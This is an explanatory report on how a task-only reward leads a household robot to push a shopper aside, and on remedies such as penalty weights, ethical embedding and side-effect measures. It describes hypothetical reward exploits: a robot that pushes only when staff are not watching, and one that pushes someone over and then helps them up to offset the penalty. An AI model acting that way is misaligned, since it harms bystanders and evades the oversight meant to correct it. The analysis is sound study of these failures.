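# Task Reward and Ethical Constraints in a Household Robot: The Case of Pushing a Shopper Aside

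## The robot, the shopper and the numbers used throughout

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Machine ethics is the study of how machines can behave well towards people. Both fields apply when a designer rewards a machine for finishing a job and the quickest way to finish it involves treating somebody badly.

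In this example, a household robot's owner sends it to a grocery store for a carton of milk. A shopper is standing in front of the shelf, reading a label. The robot could push the shopper aside and take the carton, ask the shopper to move, wait until the shopper walks on, or go home with nothing. Most people would ask. But suppose the designer rewards the robot only for getting the carton and getting it quickly. Pushing then earns slightly more reward than any other option.

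The robot's task reward is the number it receives for getting the item, minus a penalty for each time step. An ethical constraint is a requirement on how the robot may treat people, whatever the task reward favours, such as "Do not push anyone." The conflict between the two in this errand is clear without numbers, but checking whether a given remedy resolves it requires them.

### The errand as a Markov decision process

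Researchers usually write a problem like this as a Markov decision process. The store example has all five parts that *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) lists for such a process: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor.

A state is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, including whether the shopper blocks the shelf, whether the carton is still there, and whether the robot holds it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier history. So if the shopper walks on after five steps, the state must also include how many of those steps remain.

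The robot can push, ask, stand still, take the carton or walk out. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. In the store, every probability is 0 or 1, so a push always clears the shelf. Real shoppers are less predictable, but fixed outcomes let a reader check every calculation by hand.

The reward is −1 for each step and 20 for taking the carton. The step in which the robot takes the carton costs 1 like any other. Adding up the rewards over one trip gives the return:

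- Pushing takes two steps, one to push and one to take the carton, and returns 20 − 2 = 18.
- Asking takes three. The robot speaks, stands by while the shopper moves, and takes the carton, for a return of 17.
- Waiting takes six, five of them standing still, and returns 14.
- Leaving without the item takes two steps and earns nothing, so it returns −2.

A trip of *N* steps scores *v* − *N* if the robot gets an item worth *v*, and −*N* if it does not. The count starts when the robot meets the shopper and stops when it has the carton or leaves the aisle. The walk to the store does not count, and a robot that stays at home scores 0.

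The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*. At γ = 1 the return is a plain sum of the rewards, and the store example uses this value unless the text mentions a discount. This is a common choice for short tasks. Abel and colleagues give the plain sum over a fixed number of steps as a variant of the usual objective, and *Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, sets γ to 1.0 for a simulated agent that fetches medicine from a pharmacy.

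The choice of γ matters to the shopper because it changes how much the robot gains by pushing. At γ = 0.9, pushing returns 16.1 and asking about 13.5, so the advantage of pushing grows from 1 to about 2.6. Delay now lowers the robot's return both because there is a charge for the extra step and because the carton is worth less by the time the robot has it.

A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state, possibly choosing at random. One policy is "always ask". Another is "push on one trip in four and ask on the others", which has an expected return of 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 17 = 17.25. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and the purpose of training is to find one.

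The rest of this report relies mainly on the value gap, which is the return from pushing minus the return from the best option without a push. With the numbers above, it is 18 − 17 = 1. If a policy pushes with probability *p* and otherwise takes the best option without a push, its expected return is the return of that option plus *p* times the value gap. The gap is therefore the number of points per trip that the robot loses, on average, by never pushing instead of always pushing.

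### Four situations

With a gap of 1, the robot seems to give up little by behaving well. Remedies should also be tested where it has to give up more, so there are four versions of the store.

In the ordinary aisle, every option is available. With the silent shopper, asking fails, perhaps because the shopper is wearing headphones or does not realise that the robot is speaking to them. Waiting is then the best option without a push, and the value gap rises to 18 − 14 = 4.

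In the last-carton case, only one carton is left, and the shopper will take it unless the robot gets there first. Asking and waiting both lose the item, so the robot's best option without pushing is to leave at once, which returns −2. Pushing returns 18, so the gap is 18 − (−2) = 20. The gap equals the item's value because pushing and leaving take the same number of steps. The urgent errand is the same case, except that the item is worth 200 instead of 20. Pushing then returns 198, leaving still returns −2, and the gap is 200.

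| Option | Steps | Ordinary aisle | Silent shopper | Last carton | Urgent errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 198 |
| Ask | 3 | 17 | fails | loses the item | loses the item |
| Wait | 6 | 14 | 14 | loses the item | loses the item |
| Leave without the item | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Value gap** | | **1** | **4** | **20** | **200** |

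The row for staying at home does not enter the value gap, even though 0 is better than −2, because a robot already at the shelf can no longer choose to stay at home. The 0 matters before the robot sets out, because a robot that expected to come back with nothing would do better not to go.

In the ordinary aisle, the push causes the shopper some discomfort and perhaps a bruise. With the last carton, the shopper also loses the milk, despite having been there first. The numbers do not include this further difference from the first two situations.

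All these numbers are made up for illustration, and a penalty of 3 points per step would produce different gaps. The order of the four situations and the way the gaps arise matter more than the sizes of the gaps. Every push in the model is deliberate until a later section adds accidental contact, such as a bump in a crowded aisle.

Another simplification is that the robot knows which of the four situations it is in. Abel and colleagues point out that solving a Markov decision process requires knowing the current state, and that full knowledge is impossible in the real world, especially when the state includes what people want and believe. They use a more general model, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the machine acts on its observations and its estimate of what it cannot observe.

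Whether a shopper will answer is a hidden fact of this kind. Suppose the robot asks, the shopper answers with probability *q*, and the robot keeps waiting if no answer comes. The time spent asking counts towards the wait, so the robot's expected return is 17*q* + 14(1 − *q*), or 14 + 3*q*. The value gap is then 4 − 3*q*, which falls from 4 to 1 as *q* rises from 0 to 1. This is a weighted average of the gaps for the silent shopper and the ordinary aisle, so this sort of uncertainty creates no new kind of case.

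### Where the example comes from

It is unclear who first described the pushing version, but similar examples are easier to date. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) presents work by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison on a robot that must pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy and run, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line. Without some reward for good conduct, it would learn to rob the pharmacy because that is the fastest and cheapest way to get the prescription. Harrison and colleagues turned the errand into Pharmacy World, a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy, where the agent can generally get what it needs either by stealing or by dealing with the people there.

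Soon afterwards, Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discuss a supermarket shopping agent and ask whether its designer could concentrate on the shopping and leave the small ethical decisions to another part of the system. A separate task of theirs gives a reward of 20 for reaching a carton of milk and −1 for every other step. This nearly matches the reward in the store example, except that the last step has no −1 penalty. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), a robot has to get a pack of batteries from a shop and pay for it before leaving.

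Theft is a clearer example than pushing because the robot either paid or did not, whereas contact with a person ranges from brushing a sleeve to shoving. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018), which considers robots that may need to wait in lines with people, best explains what the two cases share. According to the paper, work on safe reinforcement learning treats an action as unsafe only if it leads to an undesired state. But an action can lead to a desired state and still be unacceptable. For example, the robot gets the milk whether it asks the shopper to move or pushes them aside.

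*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest current model, a grid world with ten layouts, including a grocery store. A newcomer pursues its own goals in a community that follows a norm the newcomer does not know. The newcomer can physically break the norm, just as the robot can push the shopper, and in the test episodes the shortest path always breaks it. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as requiring a queue to form an L-shape, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned before. The household robot's case differs because the robot can be expected to know already that it should not push shoppers.

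Abel and colleagues describe machine ethics systems that predate the use of reinforcement learning and work from explicit rules. In one, by Briggs and Scheutz, a robot checks an instruction against a list of conditions and rejects it if carrying it out would violate a principle. Abel and colleagues object that such a robot cannot reason about anything its designers failed to encode. They argue that reinforcement learning is general enough to cover both learning what people value and acting on it. The store example has only part of that generality, because its designer still wrote every number by hand.

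Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed the work that followed and found that most of it changes either the reward function or the policy. They also found that research teams very rarely test on the same examples, and generally compare an ethical method with a baseline that has no ethical component. Such a baseline is easy to beat, and beating it does little to help a designer choose between two ethical methods. Running each remedy on the same four situations allows that comparison, though only in a toy example.

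### Three separate questions

Forbidding the robot to push the shopper aside raises three separate questions: how to write the rule, whether the rule is right, and whether the robot will follow it. A remedy may resolve only some of them. "Just forbid it" is a natural reaction to the case, but it addresses only the first question and assumes favorable answers to the other two.

In the ordinary aisle, the robot should obviously ask rather than push, and the owner gets the milk one step later. The urgent errand is harder. Some people will think that a great enough need excuses a gentle push, while others will think the shopper's claim to be left alone is just as strong however badly a stranger needs the item. *RobotValues* (2026), a set of test scenarios for household robots, uses instructions designed to generate cases like this, where reasonable observers could disagree about what the robot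 should do. No calculation in the store can settle such a disagreement. A designer typed in the 200, which determines how hard the robot will try to get the item but not what the need would justify.

Even if everyone agrees that the robot must not push, somebody still has to put that rule into a form a training algorithm can use. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which studies such problems in miniature worlds much like the store, observes that people who give a machine a goal usually want it achieved subject to safety constraints they leave implicit. An owner who asks for milk does not add "and leave the other customers alone", so the task reward omits that constraint. When a machine exploits such an omission, DeepMind (2020) attributes the behavior to the misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. By that standard, a robot that pushes in the ordinary aisle has correctly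 learned the task it was given.

A trained robot may not follow the reward its designer wrote, even if that reward is correct, because its training may be too narrow. If every shopper in training moved aside when asked, we cannot predict how the robot will treat one who stays silent. Robots that plan with a general-purpose AI model may have had no training on this errand at all. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) found that three such planners reached their everyday goals in 67.4% of trials but followed the relevant unstated norm in only 24.7%. Li and colleagues include a useful check, a reference condition in which they give the model the norm outright. If the model still breaks the norm, lack of information cannot be the reason.

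## Why a reward that leaves out wrongdoing favours the push

Four assumptions are enough to show that the robot in the store will push the shopper aside:

- The robot follows the policy with the highest expected return.
- The return depends only on whether the robot gets the item and how many steps it takes.
- The robot is able to push the shopper.
- Pushing gets the item in fewer steps than any other option.

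Anyone who accepts all four has to accept that the robot pushes. None of them mentions a wish to hurt anybody.

The omission is easier to see if the formula for the return includes pushes:

return = 20 × (cartons taken) − (steps) + *w* × (pushes)

The task reward is this formula with *w* = 0. A designer who never thought about pushing has still set *w* to 0, which makes shoving a person exactly as acceptable as leaving them alone. The shopper then affects the return only by causing a delay, as an abandoned trolley would.

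*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The task reward nearly fits this definition, since it depends on the carton and the number of steps but not on what the robot does in those steps. A consequentialist reward could still protect the shopper to some extent by penalising a bruise, which is part of the outcome, but it would not penalise a push that leaves no trace.

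### Indifference and conflict

Suppose asking took two steps instead of three. Pushing and asking would both return 18, so "always ask", "always push" and every mixture of the two would be optimal. The robot's choice would then depend on something the designer never considered, such as the order in which the program lists the actions. If the program broke ties at random, the robot would push on half its trips. Because the returns are equal, even the smallest penalty for pushing would make "always ask" the only optimal policy.

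With the original numbers, the reward creates a conflict by giving the robot a reason to push, and the value gap measures how strong that reason is. In the ordinary aisle, the robot can get the milk without pushing, so only a single step is at stake. When there is one carton left, the milk itself is at stake, and the gap is 20.

The same reward can also produce polite behaviour. If shoved shoppers tended to stumble into the robot's way, making a push take four steps in total, pushing would return 16 and the robot would ask instead. It would look polite to an observer, even though *w* would still be zero. A designer who tested the robot only in situations where asking is quicker would not find out how it behaves when pushing is quicker.

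### Imperfect maximisers and weak robots

Trained agents rarely find the best policy. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents to score points in ten text games, and the agents averaged less than a third of the available points. So a badly trained robot might never discover that pushing the shopper aside works.

The robot might also choose partly at random. One common rule, called softmax, picks each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its estimated return. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses softmax sampling for agents in text games. If the store robot chose this way, it would push on 72% of trips in the ordinary aisle, 98% with the silent shopper and more than 99.99% with the last carton. The percentages depend on the scale of the rewards,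 which is arbitrary. But imprecision protects the shopper least where the gap in value between the options is largest, and better training removes that protection.

A robot too weak to move a person cannot push one, whatever its reward. Limiting the robot's strength is therefore a real safeguard, though the robot needs some strength to carry shopping. But a weak robot would still have a reason to get the shopper away from the shelf, and it could do so without contact. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports a user study in which 11 participants kept yielding the right of way, over 25 encounters, to a robot whose movements left them unsure whether it was trying to avoid a collision. With a more predictable robot, participants increasingly insisted on going first. In the store, a robot that drove straight at the shopper's ankles could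 earn the same 18 points as one that pushed.

Some researchers remove this incentive from the simulator. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), 20 simulated pedestrians avoid one another but do not react to the robot, so it gains nothing by driving aggressively. Real shoppers do react, and a robot that kept learning in a real store could discover this.

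### When wrongdoing costs the task something

A reward that counts only the item and the time might still discourage pushing, because people who shove strangers in shops tend to get into trouble, which takes time. In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) describes how human societies rely on such consequences. Rule-breakers face formal sanctions such as prison and informal ones from the people around them, and anyone who wants others to cooperate has to appear trustworthy.

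Suppose staff eject the robot after a push with probability *q*, and an ejected robot loses 10 points but keeps the carton. Pushing then returns 18 − 10*q* on average. In the ordinary aisle, asking returns 17, so the robot asks once *q* exceeds 0.1. In general, the robot refrains from pushing when *q* times the penalty exceeds the difference in value between pushing without ejection and the best alternative. With the last carton, the 10-point penalty cannot deter pushing, because even certain ejection leaves the robot with 8 points, against −2 for leaving politely.

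Staff could also take the carton back. An ejected robot would then lose 10 points plus the value of the item, so the penalty would be larger when the robot had more to gain by pushing.

| Situation | Value gap | Robot keeps the item: push deterred if | Robot loses the item: push deterred if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aisle | 1 | *q* > 0.1 | *q* > 0.03 |
| Silent shopper | 4 | *q* > 0.4 | *q* > 0.13 |
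| Last carton | 20 | never | *q* > 0.67 |
| Urgent errand | 200 | never | *q* > 0.95 |

Taking the item back can deter the robot in all four situations, but in the urgent errand the staff would have to catch the robot almost every time.

Staff can only eject a robot they have seen pushing, or heard about. Suppose staff watch the ordinary aisle on three trips in ten and always eject a robot that pushes in front of them, but let it keep the carton. A robot that cannot tell whether they are watching faces *q* = 0.3 and expects a return of 15 from pushing, so it always asks. If it is given a camera and software that recognises staff uniforms, it will ask on the three trips when staff are present and push on the other seven, for an average return of 17.7. Better perception has made the robot more dangerous, with no change to its reward. With the silent shopper, the robot would even get a higher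 return by standing still for up to three steps until the staff looked away, and then pushing.

In a well-known puzzle, pushing a large man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people, yet most people would not push him. Kuipers argues that such puzzles wrongly assume the wider community will never know about or judge the act. He conjectures that people do take the community into account, and he asks whether anyone would feel comfortable on a footbridge with the person who pushed. If he is right, people behave decently in large part because their reputation is at stake.

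The store robot's return covers a single trip, so it leaves out reputation, and even a lifetime ban from the store would not lower it. If the designer extended the return to cover ten more errands worth 17 points each, a ban would lower it by 170 points, and a 12% chance of a ban would deter the push for the last carton. It would still not deter the push in the urgent errand, where the gap is 200 points, or any push that nobody could report.

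### What the designer would have to foresee

One could object that this only shows that the reward is badly written, and that the designer should write a better one. I think the objection succeeds for the push itself, because anyone who sends a robot into a shop can foresee that shoppers will be in the way and can add a penalty for pushing them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "avoiding negative side effects" as one of five practical research problems. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and the designer may not be able to list every such harm.

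Suppose the designer heavily penalises pushing the shopper with the arm. The robot could still roll its basket into the shopper's legs or falsely shout that there is a fire. If either clears the shelf in one step, it returns 18, while asking still returns 17. Because the robot maximises reward, even one omission can make the list of penalties ineffective. If there are a hundred unethical ways to clear the shelf in one step and the designer penalises only ninety-nine, the optimal policy will use the remaining one.

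*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes this kind of patching as the usual practice, but a tedious one that fails for effects the designer did not foresee or observe. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) notes that it may be easy to reward an agent for making a widget, but it is hard to penalise the many possible side effects. Research on robots that move among people has accumulated a list of such penalties. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) records separate ones for hitting things, coming uncomfortably close to a person, intruding on a group and taking too long.

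Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising change to the environment as a general remedy. The simplest version measures how far the world has moved from its starting state, but they point out that a robot penalised this way would resist changes made by anyone. In the store, it might try to stop customers from filling their baskets. A better version compares what happens with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

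Even this comparison does not distinguish the push from the polite request, because in the ordinary aisle both end with the shopper standing a little to one side and one carton gone from the shelf. A measure of physical change could give them nearly the same score, although one is an assault and the other is normal behaviour in a shop. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) says the measure of change should distinguish harmful effects from neutral and good ones. It also warns that in an environment very sensitive to the agent's actions, a penalty strong enough to prevent harm may stop the agent from acting at all.

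*Be Considerate* (2021) measures harm to people more directly. Its method lowers the agent's reward when the agent reduces others' expected future return, but does not reward the agent for raising that return above its starting level. If the robot took the last carton, the method would penalise it for the shopper's lost milk. If other cartons remained, it would penalise the push only if the robot's model of the shopper included minding being shoved. The designer therefore no longer has to list forbidden acts, but the robot needs a good model of what people care about. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were still a long way from having a model rich enough for this.

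### Evidence from simulated crowds and text games

The experiments most similar to the store case involve robots crossing crowds. In *Learning a Group-Aware Policy for Robot Navigation*, Katyal, Gao and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot and pedestrians crossing a circular area, with some of the pedestrians walking together. They trained one policy with a penalty for intruding on a group's space and compared it with SARL, an earlier policy that ignores groups. They ran 250 trials of each policy in each setting.

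With five pedestrians and one group, SARL cut through the group 143 times and the group-aware policy 15 times. With ten pedestrians in about five groups, the counts were 258 and 20. The two policies reached the goal about equally often, but the group-aware policy took 8.92 seconds instead of 8.24 in the smaller crowd, and 10.21 instead of 8.72 in the larger. Cutting through groups therefore saved the robot roughly 0.7 and 1.5 seconds. The policies also differed in their networks and training, so SARL's lack of a penalty for cutting through groups may not account for the whole effect.

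Omissions like this can persist because researchers reuse one another's reward functions. *COLSON* (2025) uses one from earlier work that gives 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a smaller penalty for passing very close to someone, and 0 otherwise. A robot trained with it receives no penalty for cutting between two friends, as long as it doesn't pass very close to either.

Two papers from 2026 treat the gap as a current problem. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) say that much of the literature leaves social norms to emerge from training. They instead include yielding in the reward, so that the robot learns to stop and wait when a person is close. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) add a penalty for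 moving further into someone's personal space. They report better comfort scores in simulation while navigation remained competitive, although they measured comfort only on trips where the robot reached its goal.

Text games allow a wider range of wrongdoing. The best-known test is the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 134 games with more than 572,000 scenarios, with labels for actions that involve deception, theft, physical harm and other wrongs. Mujtaba and colleagues chose the ten games that best covered these labels and trained a separate agent on each for points alone. They also trained agents with an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts which actions are harmful so that training can lower their estimated value. The table gives violations relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

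| Agent | Share of available points | All violations | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points alone | 29.67% | 162 | 180 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.65% | 106 | 113 |

The agents trained for points committed far more harm than the random agent, so in these games the reward actively favoured wrongdoing. If they had been indifferent to harm, one might expect them to have committed about as much as the random agent. The agents with a conscience avoided most of the excess while scoring only about two percentage points lower, which suggests that the agents trained for points did not do more harm simply because they got further and had more chances to do it.

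How many points an agent gives up by avoiding violations also depends on the method. Mujtaba and colleagues adjusted the choices of agents already trained for points, without retraining them. With equal weight on points and ethics, this brought violations down to 100, but the agents' share of the points fell to 15.6%. A more recent benchmark in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) also compares success and compliance, using groups of language-model agents in 4,128 scenarios.

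The adventure game *Zork1* rewards wrongdoing. Ammanabrolu and colleagues show an excerpt in which the player breaks into a house and steals things. In the kitchen, the game gives a positive reward for conduct that has a negative moral label. In the formula for the store case, *w* would be above zero here.

Even so, most of the harm that agents did in *Zork1* did not help them progress. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained one agent to avoid actions that a model of everyday morality rated as bad, and another to prefer them. The first had a harm score of 1.02 and completed 5.22% of the game, while the second had a harm score of 4.19 and completed 5.12%. Across all 25 games in their study, the first also did slightly better, completing 3.76% on average against 3.49%. They conclude that harm and success do not always trade off, and that helping others is sometimes necessary for progress. But these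 agents completed only about a twentieth of *Zork1*, and a more capable agent could reach situations where it would lose points by refusing to steal.

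## Putting a penalty on pushing

The simplest repair is to make *w*, the value of a push in the robot's return, negative instead of 0. At −5, every push takes 5 points off the return. The penalty weight is this amount without the minus sign:

amended return = task return − (penalty weight) × (number of pushes)

The penalty changes the advantage of pushing with probability *p* from *p* × value gap to *p* × (value gap − penalty weight). If the weight is smaller than the gap, this advantage grows with *p*, and the robot does best to push every time. To prevent pushing, the weight has to exceed the gap, which makes the advantage negative for any *p* above zero, so the robot does best never to push.

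With a penalty weight just below the gap, an optimal robot will push exactly as often as it would with no penalty.

| Situation | Best return without a push | Push, weight 5 | Push, weight 25 | Push, weight 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aisle | 17 | 13 | −7 | −232 |
| Silent shopper | 14 | 13 | −7 | −232 |
| Last carton | −2 | 13 | −7 | −232 |
| Urgent errand | −2 | 193 | 173 | −52 |

With a penalty weight of 5, the robot doesn't push in the ordinary aisle or with the silent shopper, though with the silent shopper waiting beats pushing by only one point. If that shopper stayed two more steps, waiting would return 12 and the robot would push. To prevent pushing, the weight must exceed 20 for the last carton and 200 for the urgent errand.

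The effect of the weight depends on the scale of the task reward. If a designer multiplied every task reward by ten, so that the reward for milk was 200 and the penalty for each step was 10, the value gaps would also grow tenfold, and a weight of 5 would no longer protect even the shopper in the ordinary aisle. *ME* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) cites published reward functions for self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranges from −10 to −1,000. We can't tell which of those cars has the stronger incentive to avoid a crash without also knowing the reward each receives for arriving.

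### When the weight is too large

A designer who cannot foresee every errand might pick a weight of 1,000 to cover them all. This works as long as every push is deliberate. But in a crowded store, the robot will sometimes bump into people by accident, and a simple contact sensor will record the bump as a push.

Suppose the chance of such a knock is 2% per trip. In the ordinary aisle, the expected return from asking is then 17 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −3. Staying at home returns 0, so the robot stays at home. If the chance of a knock is only 0.1%, the expected return from asking is 16, and the robot goes shopping.

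In general, the robot goes shopping only if the weight times the chance of a knock is less than 17. If that chance is 2%, the weight must be below 850. Any weight between 200 and 850 gives a robot that goes shopping and does not push, even on the urgent errand. This upper limit drops as the store gets more crowded, and once the chance of a knock reaches 8.5%, no single weight will both prevent pushing and let the robot go shopping. The designer then has to make knocks rarer, perhaps by slowing the robot down, or penalize accidents less than shoves, which requires some way to tell them apart.

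A weight that is too large is easy to notice, because an owner whose robot won't leave the house will complain the same day. One that is too small may go unnoticed until the robot and a shopper both reach for the last carton. Designers who adjust the weight by trial and error will therefore tend to lower it. Trial and error is the usual method. Rigley and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to design a working reward for a grid of just 4 by 4 squares.

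### When the penalty comes late

The robot may have no sensor that detects a shove. The penalty might instead depend on the shopper complaining to staff, and the system might register it ten steps after the push. If the return is a plain sum of rewards, the delay does not change the penalty's effect, provided that the designer keeps the record of the trip open until the complaint is registered. In the store model, the trip ends when the robot has the carton, so a complaint made afterwards would not reduce its return.

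With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 25 registered ten steps after the shove counts for only 25 × 0.9^10, or about 8.7. For the last carton, pushing returns 16.1 before the penalty, as in the ordinary aisle, and leaving returns −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, so the discounted penalty must exceed 18 to deter the push. A penalty of 25 would have been enough if it had been registered within three steps. After ten steps, the designer would need a penalty of about 52.

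A better solution is to go back and assign the penalty to the step in which the robot pushed. The designer can do this in training if the robot learns from the record only after the complaints have arrived.

### Finding the smallest weight that works

A small weight doesn't deter pushing and a large one can keep the robot at home, so it would help to calculate the smallest weight that is enough. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for this, called ethical embedding. One of its examples of a norm that must hold without exception is that a robot sent to buy something should never steal it.

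The method starts with two reward functions, one for the task and one for ethics. The ethical reward function gives the agent −1 each time it breaks a norm and up to 1 for an action that the designer rates as praiseworthy. A policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much reward for praiseworthy actions as possible. The goal is to find the ethical policy that does best at the task.

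The test case of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues resembles the grocery errand. Two agents are walking to their destinations, and one finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The task reward is 20 at the destination and −1 everywhere else. The norm forbids hitting the other agent, and using the bin earns praise.

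Next, the algorithm works out which combinations of task value and ethical value the agent can achieve. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph with these two values as its axes. For a given weight, the best policy is the point with the highest weighted sum. The points that are best for at least one weight make up the convex hull, and the algorithm can ignore the rest. In the garbage problem, three policies remain.

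| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Obeys the norm but does not always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The values are low for a goal worth 20 because the agent discounts by 0.7 per step.

The last step compares the most ethical policy with the runner-up. Moving from the second row to the third lowers task value by 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 and raises ethical value by 0.12. The two policies tie at a weight of 0.84 ÷ 0.12 = 7, so any weight above 7 favors the most ethical policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. In fewer than 1,500 episodes, the agent settled on taking the garbage to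 the bin.

In the ordinary aisle, asking has a task value of 17 and involves no pushes, while pushing has a task value of 18 and involves one push. The same calculation gives a smallest weight of (18 − 17) ÷ 1 = 1, which is the value gap. Ethical embedding extends this threshold to problems with many states and many kinds of conduct, where nobody could read the gap off a table.

The garbage problem also has a weight range with no counterpart in the store. Between 5.2 and 7, the agent already obeys the norm. A higher weight is needed only for conduct that is admirable but not required, so a designer who just wanted to prevent harm could set it slightly above 5.2.

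### What the guarantee requires

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight always exists if the problem is finite and at least one ethical policy is available. If an unethical policy does better at the task than the best ethical one, its lead shrinks steadily as the weight rises and disappears at some weight. With a weight above the highest of these values, the best ethical policy scores higher than every unethical one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) relies on the same result for a simpler case with a single ethical reward function.

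The proof concerns the optimal policy, which the agent still has to find. Q-learning will find it in a small grid if it trains for long enough, but there is no such assurance for a robot with cameras in a real store. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, criticises earlier work for trusting the agent to learn properly without formal guarantees, and proposes designing the environment so that ethical conduct is in the agent's interest. The guarantee then covers the agent's incentives, not whether it learns the optimal policy. In a second test, a conversational agent learned to collect as much survey information as possible while asking its questions respectfully. This is encouraging for a robot that should ask a shopper to move, although the test did not involve physical contact.

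The weight must also be large enough in every state the robot might reach, so the state that needs the largest weight sets the minimum. For the four store situations, the weight must be above 200, even if the urgent errand comes up only once a year. In a bridge experiment in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the required weight rose from 0.53 for the starting state alone to 3.56 for all states.

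The smallest weight that works leaves little room for error. If the designer fixed the weight at 7.1 and somebody later doubled the task rewards in the garbage problem, the threshold would rise to 14 and the agent would go back to throwing the garbage at people. A household robot faces the same problem if its owner can raise the reward for an errand by marking it as urgent.

If every trip carries some chance of an accidental knock, and a knock breaks the norm, the only policy that never breaks the norm is to stay at home. The guarantee still holds, since an ethical policy exists. But at a 2% chance of a knock, the guarantee requires a weight above 850, and at any such weight the robot never goes shopping.

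Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the norms never contradict each other and set genuine moral dilemmas aside. A later paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to several values ranked by priority. The resulting behaviour depends on the ranking, which the designer still has to supply.

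### Good deeds that pay for pushes

Rewarding praiseworthy acts can undo the penalty on pushing. Suppose the store robot gains as much reward for helping a fallen person to their feet as it loses for a push. It can then push the shopper over, help them up and take the last carton. At a weight of 25, the push subtracts 25 and the help adds 25. The trip lasts one step longer, and the return is 17, compared with −2 for leaving politely.

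Raising the weight does not help, because it raises the reward for helping by as much as the penalty for pushing. If helping earned only half the penalty for pushing, a large enough weight would work again, but it would have to exceed 38 instead of 20. The guarantee from ethical embedding does not cover this case, because it requires a policy that both obeys the norm and collects all the praise. No such policy exists here, since nobody needs helping up until the robot has pushed them.

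*Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a robot nanny with the same incentive. The robot values a rescued child at 0.5 and a child in the water at −0.2. If it adds these values, it gains 0.3 by pushing a child into a lake and pulling them out, and it can do this repeatedly.

Yun and colleagues tried scoring the whole sequence of events instead. Averaging the values does not solve the problem, because a robot that rescues a child from the water scores 0.15, and so does one that then throws the child back and rescues them again. Another score ignores everything good and counts only the bad states that follow the starting one. It correctly ranks the single rescue, at 0, above the double rescue, at −0.1. But a robot that leaves the child in the water also scores 0, so it has no reason to perform even the first rescue. A third version, which counts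 repeated bad states less heavily, has the same defect. Yun and colleagues thought such a score should have nine properties, and one of them is missing from all three versions.

For a grocery errand, it makes sense to penalise pushing without rewarding kindness, since the robot does not need a reward for rescuing anyone. In their review, Vishwanath and colleagues found that some systems treat ethics as an additional reward, while others only penalise unethical behaviour. Using only penalties removes the incentive to stage a rescue, but the reward for getting the milk can still outweigh the penalty for a push.

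### Replacing the weighted sum
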